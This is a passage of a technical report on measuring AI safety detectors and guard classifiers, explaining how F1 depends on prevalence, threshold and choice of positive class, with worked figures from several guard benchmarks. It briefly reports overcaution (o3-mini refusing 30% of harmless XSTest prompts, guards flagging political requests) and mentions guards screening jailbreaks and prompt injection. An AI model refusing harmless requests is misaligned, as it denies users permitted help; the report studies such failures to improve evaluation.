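These correlations are exploratory. Wang and colleagues planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and ran each model once per benchmark. Many of the models come from the same few developers, and the knowledge tests do not cover planning or tool use. With 18 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so the lack of a detected link is weak evidence that none exists. These limitations do not affect the result for the always-flag baseline, which follows from the class sizes. Wang and colleagues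 recommend publishing the full confusion matrix and not relying on F1 alone where true negatives matter.

### A test set without safe text

A shortage of safe cases can do more harm when developers use the test set to adjust the detector. If every case is hazardous, p is 1 and the formula becomes 2r / (1 + r). This no longer includes the false-positive rate, so flagging every case maximises F1.

In *Baszta*, for example, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) present a classifier that labels Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They tested it on *Gadzi Język*, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, of which 505 are labelled as crime and none is safe in all five categories. They used about a third of the prompts to set the threshold for each category, along with a "temperature", a number that divides the model's raw score before it is converted to a probability.

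The fitted threshold for crime was 0.025, so the classifier would flag a text if it put the probability of crime at 2.5% or more. The fitted temperature raised the predicted probability of crime to about 30% for a typical safe text. With these settings, the classifier flagged crime in 100% of safe texts from another source.

Górski and colleagues then refitted the same model on a collection that included safe text.

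| Fitted on | Safe texts flagged | Micro F1 on *Gadzi Język* | Macro F1 on *Gadzi Język* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gadzi Język* | 100% | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| A collection with 1,741 safe texts out of 4,522 | 5.5% | 0.778 | 0.496 |

Micro F1 pools the decisions for all five categories, and macro F1 is the plain average of the five F1 scores. Both fell with the refit, so a developer who looked only at this benchmark would have kept the settings that flag all safe text. The 5.5% may be somewhat optimistic, because the safe texts resemble the training data, which also contained 4.7% of the collection's distinct texts.

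Górski and colleagues also calculated a baseline for the 333 prompts they held back to compare their classifier with a rival. A program that always answers "crime" had a micro F1 of 0.910 on these prompts. Their classifier scored 0.929 and the rival 0.903, with both classifiers tuned on the same cases. The program's macro F1 was only 0.197, because it scored zero in four of the five categories.

### Rebalancing HINTBench

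Some benchmark builders check their results by balancing the classes afterwards. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can recognise agent records in which the agent caused harm through its own mistakes, without any attack. The main test has 400 unsafe records and 136 safe ones, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.855 on the unsafe class. Only six of the 13 general-purpose models and none of the six specialised guards scored higher.

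The paper's main score is the average of the F1 for unsafe records and the F1 for safe records. A system that always answers "unsafe" scores only 0.43 on this measure. As a further check, the researchers combined the 136 safe records with 136 randomly drawn unsafe ones and recalculated the scores, repeating this five times. The paper also gives results for each class, so readers can compare its rebalanced scores with those from the prevalence formula.

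| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 75%, published | F1 at 50%, published | F1 at 50%, formula | F1 at 10%, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 24.3% | 0.894 | 0.833 | 0.826 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 11.8% | 0.843 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.54 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 95.8% | 92.6% | 0.843 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.19 |
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.855 | n/a | 0.667 | 0.18 |

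The formula comes within one point of the published scores in all three cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and the AgentDoG guard have the same F1 on the original set, but they are 14 points apart on the balanced one, where the guard does no better than the baseline.

The detector that scores best on a balanced test set may not be the best one for a site where unsafe records are rare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores higher than Opus when 75% or 50% of records are unsafe, but Opus is ahead at 10% because it raises half as many false alarms. When hazards are very rare, F1 is roughly 2p × r/f, where p is the share of hazardous cases, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, so the detector with the highest ratio of recall to false-positive rate has the highest F1. The evaluation prompt also included an instruction for the general-purpose models to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt, and a different instruction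 might change both their recall and their false-positive rate.

Averaging over the five draws did not reduce the uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because every draw contained the same 136 safe records. Opus raised false alarms on 16 of those records, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 18% for its false-positive rate.

### How natural is a natural rate?

Other builders try to match the share of hazardous cases in real use. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) developed a guard classifier for Taiwanese users from a pool of 18,134 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe. They describe this share as the natural distribution because it is close to the rate in ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot prompts in the June guard-classifier comparison.

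However, the rate resulted from how the pool was assembled. Of its 1,302 unsafe prompts, a language model wrote 633, and 621 came from posts on a discussion forum. Only 48 came from real chatbot conversations. Those conversations contained 21,012 distinct prompts, from which an automatic filter picked 930 for people to label. If the filter missed no unsafe prompts, the prevalence among distinct chatbot prompts was 0.23%, about one-thirtieth of the rate in the pool. The true figure is probably higher, because automatic filters miss some cases.

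Chu and colleagues used the 7.18% rate for training, but 20% of the 665 prompts in their test set are unsafe. TWGuard found 125 of the 133 unsafe prompts and flagged one of the 532 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.965. Llama Guard 3, the model they trained it from, found 75 unsafe prompts and flagged 14 safe ones.

| Prevalence | TWGuard F1 | TWGuard F1 over the interval for its false-positive rate | Llama Guard 3 F1 |
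|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the test) | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 7.18% | 0.96 | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 0.23% | 0.68 | 0.29 to 0.90 | 0.09 |

One false alarm in 532 safe prompts is compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.03% to 1.1%. That uncertainty barely affects F1 when 20% of cases are hazardous, but when only 0.23% are, the detector could be good or its alarms could be mostly false. A test for a service where hazards are very rare needs thousands of safe cases.

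### Hard and easy safe cases

Adding safe cases to a detector's test set helps only if they resemble those it will be used on. In the opening example, 9,000 extra images of an empty floor cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.45%. Suppose an assessor uses the lower rate to predict precision at a site where 1% of images show a hazard. At 80% recall, the predicted precision is 64%. If the site's safe images are as difficult as the original ones, precision will be only 14%.

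A balanced test also makes hard safe cases look unimportant. The spill detector's false-positive rate was 2.9% or 10.5%, depending on the share of mopped floors. With a recall of 90%, its F1 at 50% prevalence would be 0.93 at the lower rate and 0.90 at the higher one. At 1% prevalence, the corresponding scores would be 0.38 and 0.15.

Chu and colleagues took their safe cases from text that automatic tools had rated low in toxicity, which probably made false alarms less likely. Their annotators also judged 1,850 of the more suspicious prompts to be safe, and testing on prompts like those would be harder. Even in the easier test, some topics were harder than others. In its strict mode, the guard model Qwen3Guard raised 21 false alarms, 18 of them on political prompts, including a request to write a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. If political prompts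 were twice as common, its false-positive rate would rise from 3.9% to roughly 7%.

The R-Judge audit also indicates that the choice of safe cases matters. The model o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of R-Judge's safe records, but it refused 30% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain words typical of unsafe requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because judging a record and answering a prompt are different tasks. But a model with a low false-positive rate on one set of safe cases can still be overcautious on another.

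A builder can collect hard safe cases by listing the harmless things most likely to be mistaken for each hazard, such as a puddle of clean water for a chemical spill or a novelist's question about poison for a real threat. The builder can also run an early detector on ordinary footage or messages and keep its false alarms, though a test with only those as safe cases would overstate the false-positive rate. As with obvious and subtle hazards, the builder should report results for hard and ordinary safe cases separately.

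### Recalculating the score for a site

An assessor who knows a detector's recall and false-positive rate can estimate its precision and F1 at any prevalence:

1. Record r and f separately, with the number of cases behind each and a confidence interval.
2. Estimate the prevalence at the site as a range, using the same unit as the test (frames, events or messages).
3. Calculate precision and F1 for the middle and both ends of that range.
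4. Repeat the calculation with the ends of the intervals for r and f.

Suppose a detector finds 180 of 200 hazards and flags 50 of 1,000 safe cases. Its recall is 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 93%), and its false-positive rate is 5% (95% confidence interval 3.8% to 6.5%). A sample of footage suggests that between 0.5% and 2% of cases at the site are hazardous.

| Assumptions | Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
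|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.5% | 85% | 6.5% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Middle | 1% | 90% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Favourable | 2% | 93% | 3.8% | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The outer rows each combine three extremes, so the true result is likely to be closer to the middle. Varying only the prevalence still gives an F1 of 0.15 to 0.41. Measuring prevalence more precisely would therefore narrow the range more than testing the detector on more cases would. The benchmark's F1 of 0.84, at a prevalence of 17%, is far above the range.

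The calculation assumes that r and f are the same at the site as in the test. Balayla treats recall and specificity as independent of prevalence, which holds if only the proportions of hazardous and safe cases change. The formula matched HINTBench's rebalanced scores so well because drawing unsafe records at random leaves their difficulty unchanged on average. The assumption fails if the mix of cases within either class differs, or if someone changes the threshold to suit the new prevalence.

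In one HINTBench experiment, detectors saw each unsafe record only up to the first risky action, along with an equal number of partial safe records. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell from 87.5% on complete records to 40.3%, and its false-positive rate fell from 24.3% to 6.5%. Based on the rates from complete records, its F1 at 50% prevalence should have been 0.83, but it was 0.55. An operator who wants to stop an agent partway through a task needs to measure r and f on partial records, because correcting for prevalence can't derive them from complete ones.

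### Fixed quality bands

Labels for fixed ranges of F1 do not account for prevalence. garak, a tool for finding weaknesses in language models, uses detectors to check whether a model's response shows a particular failure. *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how garak ranks these detectors by F1 and puts each into one of five bands. The table shows the prevalence at which two detectors would fall into each band: the one from the start of this section, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the always-flag baseline.

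| Band | F1 | Prevalence for the 90% / 5% detector | Prevalence for always-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Above 0.8 | Above 12.5% | Above 66.7% |
| Good | 0.6 to 0.8 | 4.3% to 12.5% | 42.9% to 66.7% |
| Moderate | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.9% to 4.3% | 25% to 42.9% |
| Poor | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.7% to 1.9% | 11.1% to 25% |
| Critical | 0.2 or less | Below 0.7% | Below 11.1% |

The same detector can be rated "excellent" or "critical" depending on the test set. A detector that flags every case would be rated "good" on R-Judge and "excellent" on HINTBench. The bands are reasonable for comparing detectors on test sets with similar prevalence, but the option to balance the datasets is off in the sample output in garak's documentation, so prevalence may differ between detectors.

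The documentation also cautions that some uses call for high precision and others for high recall, and that F1 may mean little for detectors that only search for a fixed string. The tool also stores recall for both classes, so a user can derive r and f and recalculate the score. It computes confidence intervals for F1 by resampling the hazardous and safe cases separately. This keeps prevalence fixed, so the intervals don't reflect uncertainty about prevalence at a site.

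### The case for balanced test sets

When hazards are rare, a balanced test set needs fewer labeled cases than a random sample to measure recall precisely. Suppose a builder can label 1,000 cases. If half are hazardous and the detector finds 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 87% to 92%. A random sample of the same size from a site with 1% prevalence would contain about ten hazards, and finding nine of them would give an interval of 60% to 98%. The builder would need to label about 50,000 randomly sampled cases to get 500 hazards.

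A balanced test is less efficient for estimating precision at a site where hazards are rare. The ratio of correct to false alarms there is

(p / (1 − p)) × (r / f),

so the estimate depends on r/f, and a small f is hard to measure. With 500 safe cases and 25 false alarms, the interval for the false-positive rate is 3.4% to 7.3%. At 1% prevalence and 90% recall, precision could then be anywhere from 11% to 21%. If hazardous and safe cases cost the same to label, r is near 90% and f near 5%, the most precise estimate of r/f comes from a test with about 13 safe cases for every hazardous one.

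That would leave only about 71 hazards in a test of 1,000 cases, too few to report recall separately for each hazard category. A builder who needs both figures can include every available hazardous case, then use the rest of the budget for safe cases, which are usually easier to find. The resulting prevalence reflects only the supply of cases and the budget, so the builder should publish the numbers of hazardous and safe cases beside any F1 score.

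## Choosing the threshold and the score

Most detectors compute an internal score for each case, often an estimated probability that the case is hazardous, and flag the case if the score reaches a threshold. The choice of threshold is linked to the choice of measure for reporting the results, because the threshold that gives the best value of one measure can give a poor value of another.

### Trading misses for false alarms

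Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 images one of six probabilities, and 100 of the images show a hazard. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match the observed frequencies. For example, 12 of the 30 images given a probability of 0.4 show a hazard.

| Threshold | Images with exactly this probability | Hazards among them | Hazards found in total | Hazards missed | False alarms | F1 |
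|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 64 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 48 | 52 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 12 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 24 | 84 | 16 | 126 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 9 | 93 | 7 | 207 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 700 | 7 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0.18 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 finds 24 more hazards and adds 96 false alarms. Reducing both missed hazards and false alarms at once takes a better detector, because moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

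A developer who tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the best F1 will usually report too high a figure, because the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose ten thresholds are equally good and their measured F1 scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.046 too high on average. In practice, different thresholds flag mostly the same cases, so their scores are not independent and the bias is normally smaller, but it always inflates the reported F1.

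The threshold with the highest F1 on a sample may owe its score partly to luck. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, call this a winner's curse and argue that F1 is particularly prone to it. They simulated a detector whose scores carried no information, so the best policy for F1 was to flag everything. When hazards were rare, choosing the threshold by measured F1 typically led to flagging only a small fraction of cases, even when the sample contained a million cases. This happens because a high threshold flags so few cases that one or two lucky hits can make its F1 look good.

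The builder therefore needs a tuning set for choosing the threshold, separate from both the training data and the test set. The tuning set also has to contain realistic safe cases, or the builder may choose a threshold like that of the Polish text classifier that flagged all safe text. In a comparison, every detector's threshold should be chosen the same way. With the common default threshold of 0.5, the detector in the table has an F1 of 0.60, so it could score lower than a slightly worse detector with a tuned threshold.

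### The price of a miss implied by F1

Lipton and colleagues proved that, if the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1. The reason is easiest to see with F1 written as

F1 = 2TP / (number of flagged cases + number of hazardous cases).

Flagging one more case with probability s adds 2s to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1, so the detector should stop flagging when s falls to F1 / 2. In the example, the best F1 is 0.63 and half of that is 0.32, so the detector should flag the images at 0.4 and leave those at 0.2, which matches the table.

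Any threshold t implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Flagging a case with probability t has a chance t of preventing a miss and a chance 1 − t of raising a false alarm. If the operator is indifferent about flagging that case, one miss must be as bad as (1 − t) / t false alarms. When t is half the best F1, one miss is as bad as 2 / F1 − 1 false alarms.

| Best achievable F1 | Threshold | False alarms per miss |
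|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.63 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |

This calculation ignores the nature of the hazard. If two detectors are equally good, maximising F1 gives a missed solvent fire the same weight, measured in false alarms, as a missed puddle. That weight falls as a detector improves. It also depends on the test set, since F1 varies with prevalence. With the same detector, a miss could count as 1.2 false alarms on a balanced test set and 4 or more on one where hazards are rare. Because F1 can't exceed 1, a miss never counts as less than one false alarm, so maximising F1 is unsuitable where a false alarm does more harm than a miss.

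The best threshold also depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues consider a case with a probability of 0.1. To maximise F1, a system should flag it if every other case in the batch has a lower probability. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.33, so the system should not flag it.

Averaging F1 over categories can make matters worse. Lipton and colleagues built a system that tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853, and set the thresholds to maximise the average F1 across terms. For rare terms that the system could barely recognise, the best thresholds were close to zero, so it assigned several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. A hazard detector tuned this way could raise constant alarms for the hazards it recognises worst and still have a respectable average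 F1.

An operator can avoid these problems by first deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed spill. If a laboratory decides on 20, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 20), or about 0.05. At that threshold, the detector flags every image with a probability of 0.1 or more, misses 7 spills and raises 207 false alarms. Counting each miss as 20 false alarms, the total is 7 × 20 + 207 = 347, compared with 40 × 20 + 30 = 830 at the threshold with the best F1.

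*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach for medicine. One of its examples is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians in different countries gave thresholds from 5%, which accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one, to 40%, which accepts up to 1.5. Maximising F1 would give the 10% threshold only if the model's best F1 was 0.2.

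### Which class is positive

F1 also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive, even when the detector's decisions are the same. At the threshold of 0.4, the example detector has 60 true positives, 40 false negatives, 30 false positives and 870 true negatives. With "hazard" as the positive class, F1 is 120 / 190 = 0.63. With "safe" as the positive class, the 870 safe images that it correctly passed become the true positives, and F1 is 1,740 / 1,810 = 0.96.

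Some published safety work uses the second convention. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained models to predict from camera images whether a robot would still be safe some steps later. They treat "safe" as positive, so a false positive is an unsafe situation that the model predicted would be safe. Their false-positive rate is therefore what this report calls a miss rate for hazard detectors.

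One of their tasks is a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, where safe means the pole leans no more than six degrees. Three of their eight models had the same F1, 99.65%, when predicting ten steps ahead.

| Model | F1 for "safe" | Unsafe situations predicted safe |
|---|---|---|
| Composite BiLSTM | 99.65% | 3.09% |
| Monolithic CNN | 99.65% | 8.41% |
| Composite LSTM | 99.65% | 10.38% |

A reader who saw only the F1 column could not choose between the three models, but the worst of them missed more than three times as many unsafe situations as the best. Mao and colleagues regard these errors as a major concern, so they also publish the false-positive rate, which is the share of unsafe situations that a model predicted to be safe. The F1 scores are so high that they allow only about 0.7 errors per 100 correctly predicted safe situations. If the three models had the same test set, at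 most about 6% of the situations in it can have been unsafe, and a program that always answered "safe" would have had an F1 of at least 0.97.

### Seven other scores on the same detector

Some alternatives to F1 need only the four counts at one threshold. Fβ is a version of F1 with adjustable weights:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

With β = 2, the usual choice for favouring recall, each miss counts four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the detector's answers and the labels, and runs from −1 to 1:

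MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Expected loss is the number of false alarms plus the number of misses times a weight, which is how many false alarms one miss counts as. The table gives all of these for the example detector, with a weight of 20.

| Threshold | F1 | F2 | Balanced accuracy | MCC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.544 | 1,284 |
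| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.590 | 1,052 |
| 0.4 | **0.63** | 0.61 | 0.78 | **0.594** | 830 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | **0.69** | **0.85** | 0.516 | 446 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.66 | **0.85** | 0.458 | **347** |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.50 | undefined | 900 |

Maximising F2 gives a lower threshold than maximising F1, but the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss still changes with the detector. By the same argument as for F1, the best threshold is Fβ / (1 + β²), which is 0.14 here, so one miss counts as much as about six false alarms. With a perfect detector, it would count as much as four.

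Balanced accuracy, like MCC, gives the same value whichever class is treated as positive. The number of false alarms that count as much as one miss depends on the proportion of positives in the test set. Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising recall plus specificity amounts to setting the threshold at the prevalence. That number is therefore nine at the example's 10% prevalence, and it would be one on a balanced test. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 give the same balanced accuracy in the example because the images scored 0.1 lie exactly at the prevalence.

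Two further metrics use the detector's internal scores and average over all thresholds. The area under the ROC curve, which is the AUC from the deepfake tests, is 0.91 for the example detector. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over the range of recall. For the same detector it is 0.63, estimated with a common approximation called average precision.

The ROC area does not depend on prevalence, but the precision-recall area, measured here as average precision, does. If the test had ten times as many safe images of the same kind, the ROC area would still be 0.91, but average precision would fall to 0.24. ADNEX also has an ROC area of 0.91, but its precision-recall area is 0.89 on a test where 49% of the tumours were malignant.

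In *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, Li (2024) compared 18 measures in 156 simulated settings with different prevalences. The ROC area varied least, both in its values for individual models and in its ranking of them, which helps when comparing detectors tested on different sets. But it doesn't show how many alarms an operator should expect at the site's own prevalence, or whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from the ADNEX cancer model by 100 would leave the area unchanged, although decisions based on those probabilities would then rule out advanced surgery for even the most obvious cancers.

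Recall at a fixed false-positive rate describes a single operating point. With a limit of 1%, the example detector must use the threshold of 0.9 and its recall is 36%, while a limit of 5% lets it use 0.4 and raises recall to 60%. This measure suits a service with a firm limit on how often it can interrupt harmless use. A chatbot that receives ten million harmless messages a day would block 100,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimum levels of recall or specificity in medicine, because the threshold needed to reach them may not match how much harm each kind of error does.

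Checking a strict limit on the false alarm rate also takes many safe cases. With 300 safe cases, a 1% limit allows three false alarms, but if a detector raises exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is 0.3% to 2.9%.

Net benefit is closely related to expected cost. It is the number of hazards found minus the number of false alarms divided by the price of a miss, all as a share of the cases:

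Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t).

If a miss is given the weight of 20 false alarms, the threshold of 0.1 has a net benefit of 82.7 hazards per 1,000 images. The threshold with the best F1 has a net benefit of 58.5, barely more than the 55 from flagging every image. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit over a range of plausible weights, which is often enough to settle the choice. Here the threshold of 0.1 has the highest net benefit for any weight between 9 and 99 false alarms per miss, so the laboratory doesn't have to agree on exactly 20.

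| Score | What it needs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Fβ | A choice of β | True negatives, and a price that changes with the score |
| Balanced accuracy | Counts for both classes | How many alarms are false at the site |
| MCC | All four counts | The price of a miss, and the effect of prevalence on the score |
| Area under the ROC curve | An internal score for every case | Performance at the threshold in use |
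| Area under the precision-recall curve | An internal score for every case | True negatives, and performance at the threshold in use |
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | Internal scores and many safe cases | Precision at the site, and performance at other limits |
| Expected cost or net benefit | A price for a miss and realistic prevalence | Whether misses or false alarms caused the loss |

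### Reasoning and strict false-positive limits

The choice of score can reverse a design decision. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested whether language models are better detectors when they write out their reasoning before answering. It ran each model with and without reasoning and derived the model's internal score from the probability it gave to the word "unsafe". The safety tests used nine evaluation sets of user prompts and chatbot responses, including ToxicChat and XSTest, and the table gives averages over those sets.

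| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, without | Recall at 1% false positives, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of three of the four models but lowered recall for all four when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%. At its ordinary threshold, the fine-tuned Llama with reasoning found 76.9% of unsafe texts and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At the 1% limit, it found only 13.8% of unsafe texts.

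Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. With reasoning, most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, including those for wrong answers. In one example, a harmless prompt started with a 9% probability of being unsafe and reached 99% by the end of the model's reasoning. If false alarms score as high as the clearest hazards, a threshold strict enough to exclude the false alarms also excludes most of the hazards. With a 5% limit, the gap for the fine-tuned Llama was smaller, at 62.6% without reasoning and 46.0% with it.

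The ROC area can fail to reflect this effect. Chegini and colleagues also tested detectors of hallucinations, which are answers that the supplied documents do not support. For one of these detectors, Lynx-8B, reasoning raised the ROC area from 0.84 to 0.88 but lowered recall at the 1% limit from 46.5% to 35.4%.

Reasoning sometimes helped. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised it to 79.2%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Chegini and colleagues also applied the limit to each dataset separately. An operator has to pick one threshold before seeing the messages, so recall in use could be lower in either mode.

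### Publishing the two rates separately

Some benchmark builders report the errors separately instead of combining them. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised guard classifiers and general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. They give each system's detection rate (recall), false-positive rate, delay and cost, with 95% intervals for the rates. None of the three works for a vendor of guards. They argue that a composite score hides which system to pick, because the right trade-off depends on the deployment. A guard that detects 95% of attacks but adds three seconds and a dollar to each call can't replace one that detects 90% in a tenth of a second for a tenth of a cent.

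F1 would be a particularly poor summary of results on their test of user messages, which has 1,100 harmful and 300 benign inputs. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.88. A guard with 95% recall would have an F1 of 0.97 if it flagged 2% of the benign inputs and 0.94 if it flagged 30%, although it would interrupt harmless users 15 times as often at the higher rate.

On this kind of content, the best specialised guards and the best general-purpose models both detected 93% to 96% of harmful cases, with similarly low false-positive rates, but the specialised guards were typically about five times as fast. For jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false-positive rate, but they were slower, and the closed frontier models among them cost 10 to 100 times as much. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection,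 where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

Reporting the rates separately does not fix a weak test set. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, so their false-positive rates probably understate how often a guard would wrongly flag ambiguous messages. A guard that flagged none of the 300 benign inputs could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. They ran the test five times, which shows how much a system's answers vary but adds no new benign inputs.

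### The dispute over F1

Powers argues that a better system can have a lower F1, and found that software that labels the grammatical role of words can score well by always giving a word the same label. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun has an F1 of 0.95 on that word. Powers reports that developers commonly raised their scores by replacing principled methods with such guesses.

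Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by two requirements. A measure should be "proper", meaning that no model has a better expected score than one that gives the correct probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or properly weigh the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both requirements, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither.

F1 fails the first requirement, as the example detector shows. The detector's probabilities are correct, and its F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 is 0.60. If it wrongly reported 0.6 for the images whose true probability is 0.4, its F1 would rise to 0.63. F1 also fails the second requirement. It is more than a statistical description because it weighs misses against false alarms, but nobody chose the weights on the basis of harm.

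Critics of F1 disagree on what should replace it. Powers favours measures built from recall and the false-positive rate, such as informedness (recall plus specificity minus one), which medical statisticians call the Youden index. Van Calster and colleagues reject the index for choosing thresholds because it treats recall and specificity as equally important, which they say is almost never right in medicine.

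Some detection tasks, like library searches, have no countable true negatives. A camera system that draws a box around each hazard correctly leaves an indefinite number of other boxes undrawn, and a video detector scored by events has no natural count of non-events. Precision, recall and F1 are still defined in these tasks, but specificity, balanced accuracy, MCC and the ROC area are not, which is an argument for using F1. Powers accepts this argument for information retrieval. It is weaker for hazard detection, because expected cost can also be calculated from misses and false alarms alone. Evaluators who can't agree on how to weigh misses against false alarms can still publish recall and false alarms per hour.

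The other defence is that people sometimes need a single number to rank systems on one fixed test. Lipton and colleagues accept this, although they consider precision and recall more informative when reported separately. Prevalence is the same for every system on a fixed test, which removes one of the main objections to F1. The choice of measure may also matter little in practice. Li trained five models to predict reoffending among 6,214 people, 45% of whom reoffended. F1, balanced accuracy, MCC and the ROC area all gave the same top two models in the same order, though precision ranked the second above the first. Li cautions that this is one case with fairly balanced classes.

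Whether a ranking by F1 is safe to use depends on how the detectors differ. If one finds more hazards than another and raises fewer false alarms, it will have a higher F1 and a lower expected cost, however misses are weighted against false alarms. If it finds more hazards but also raises more false alarms, the better choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the rows for 0.4 and 0.1 in the example came from two competing products. The first would have the higher F1 (0.63 against 0.47), but the second would be the better choice for any operator who considers a miss worse than about 5.4 false alarms.

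## A published benchmark worked through: hazards in laboratory images

LabHazVision is a set of 1,207 generated images of laboratories, each labelled hazardous or non-hazardous. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built it to test whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could monitor a laboratory through a camera. Their paper, *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models*, gives enough detail to check most of the decisions behind its F1 scores.

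### From written scenarios to labels

The images are based on 404 written scenarios from LabSafety Bench, which *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduced to test how well AI models understand laboratory risks. Some of the scenarios describe things that could go wrong but haven't, so Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, relabel them all, marking a scenario hazardous only if the text described an actual violation or incident. The hazardous example in its instructions was a researcher tearing a glove while handling bacterial cultures, and the non-hazardous example was a technician in full protective equipment spinning infectious samples in a sealed centrifuge.

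In this benchmark, a hazard is a violation in progress rather than a risky object, and a still image can't show every violation. Chakraborty and colleagues dropped ten scenarios for this reason, such as an untrained person operating a machine, so the benchmark does not test whether a detector can find such hazards.

Some of the models tested had trouble distinguishing risks from violations. In a text-only test, each model received a scene graph, which is a structured list of the objects in a scene, their condition and their relationships. A second version of the graph added each object's inherent risks, such as "flammable". With the risks added, the precision of Meta's Llama 3.2 fell from 0.86 to 0.64, and that of Mistral Medium 3 from 0.88 to 0.68. The added facts were correct, but the models probably treated some risky objects as violations.

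Two people reviewed GPT-5's labels, and their agreement was perfect (kappa 1.0), but they saw each proposed label next to its scenario, so they did not label the cases independently. The text labels are probably still sound, because a proposed label is less likely to sway reviewers when a short text describes an explicit violation than when the judgement is subjective. However, the kappa covers only the text, and an image generated from a hazardous scenario may not show the hazard.

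### How one model selected the images

After the review, 394 scenarios remained. GPT-5 turned each into a scene graph, and Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro produced five images from each graph, drawn as if from a ceiling camera. Both classes came from the same generator, so a detector can't infer an image's label from its origin.

The prompt for safe scenes specified a clean, organised and compliant laboratory, while the prompt for hazardous scenes specified a clean laboratory that clearly showed the hazard. Working laboratories are rarely this tidy and their hazards are rarely this clear, so both classes are probably easier to recognise in LabHazVision than in images from a real camera.

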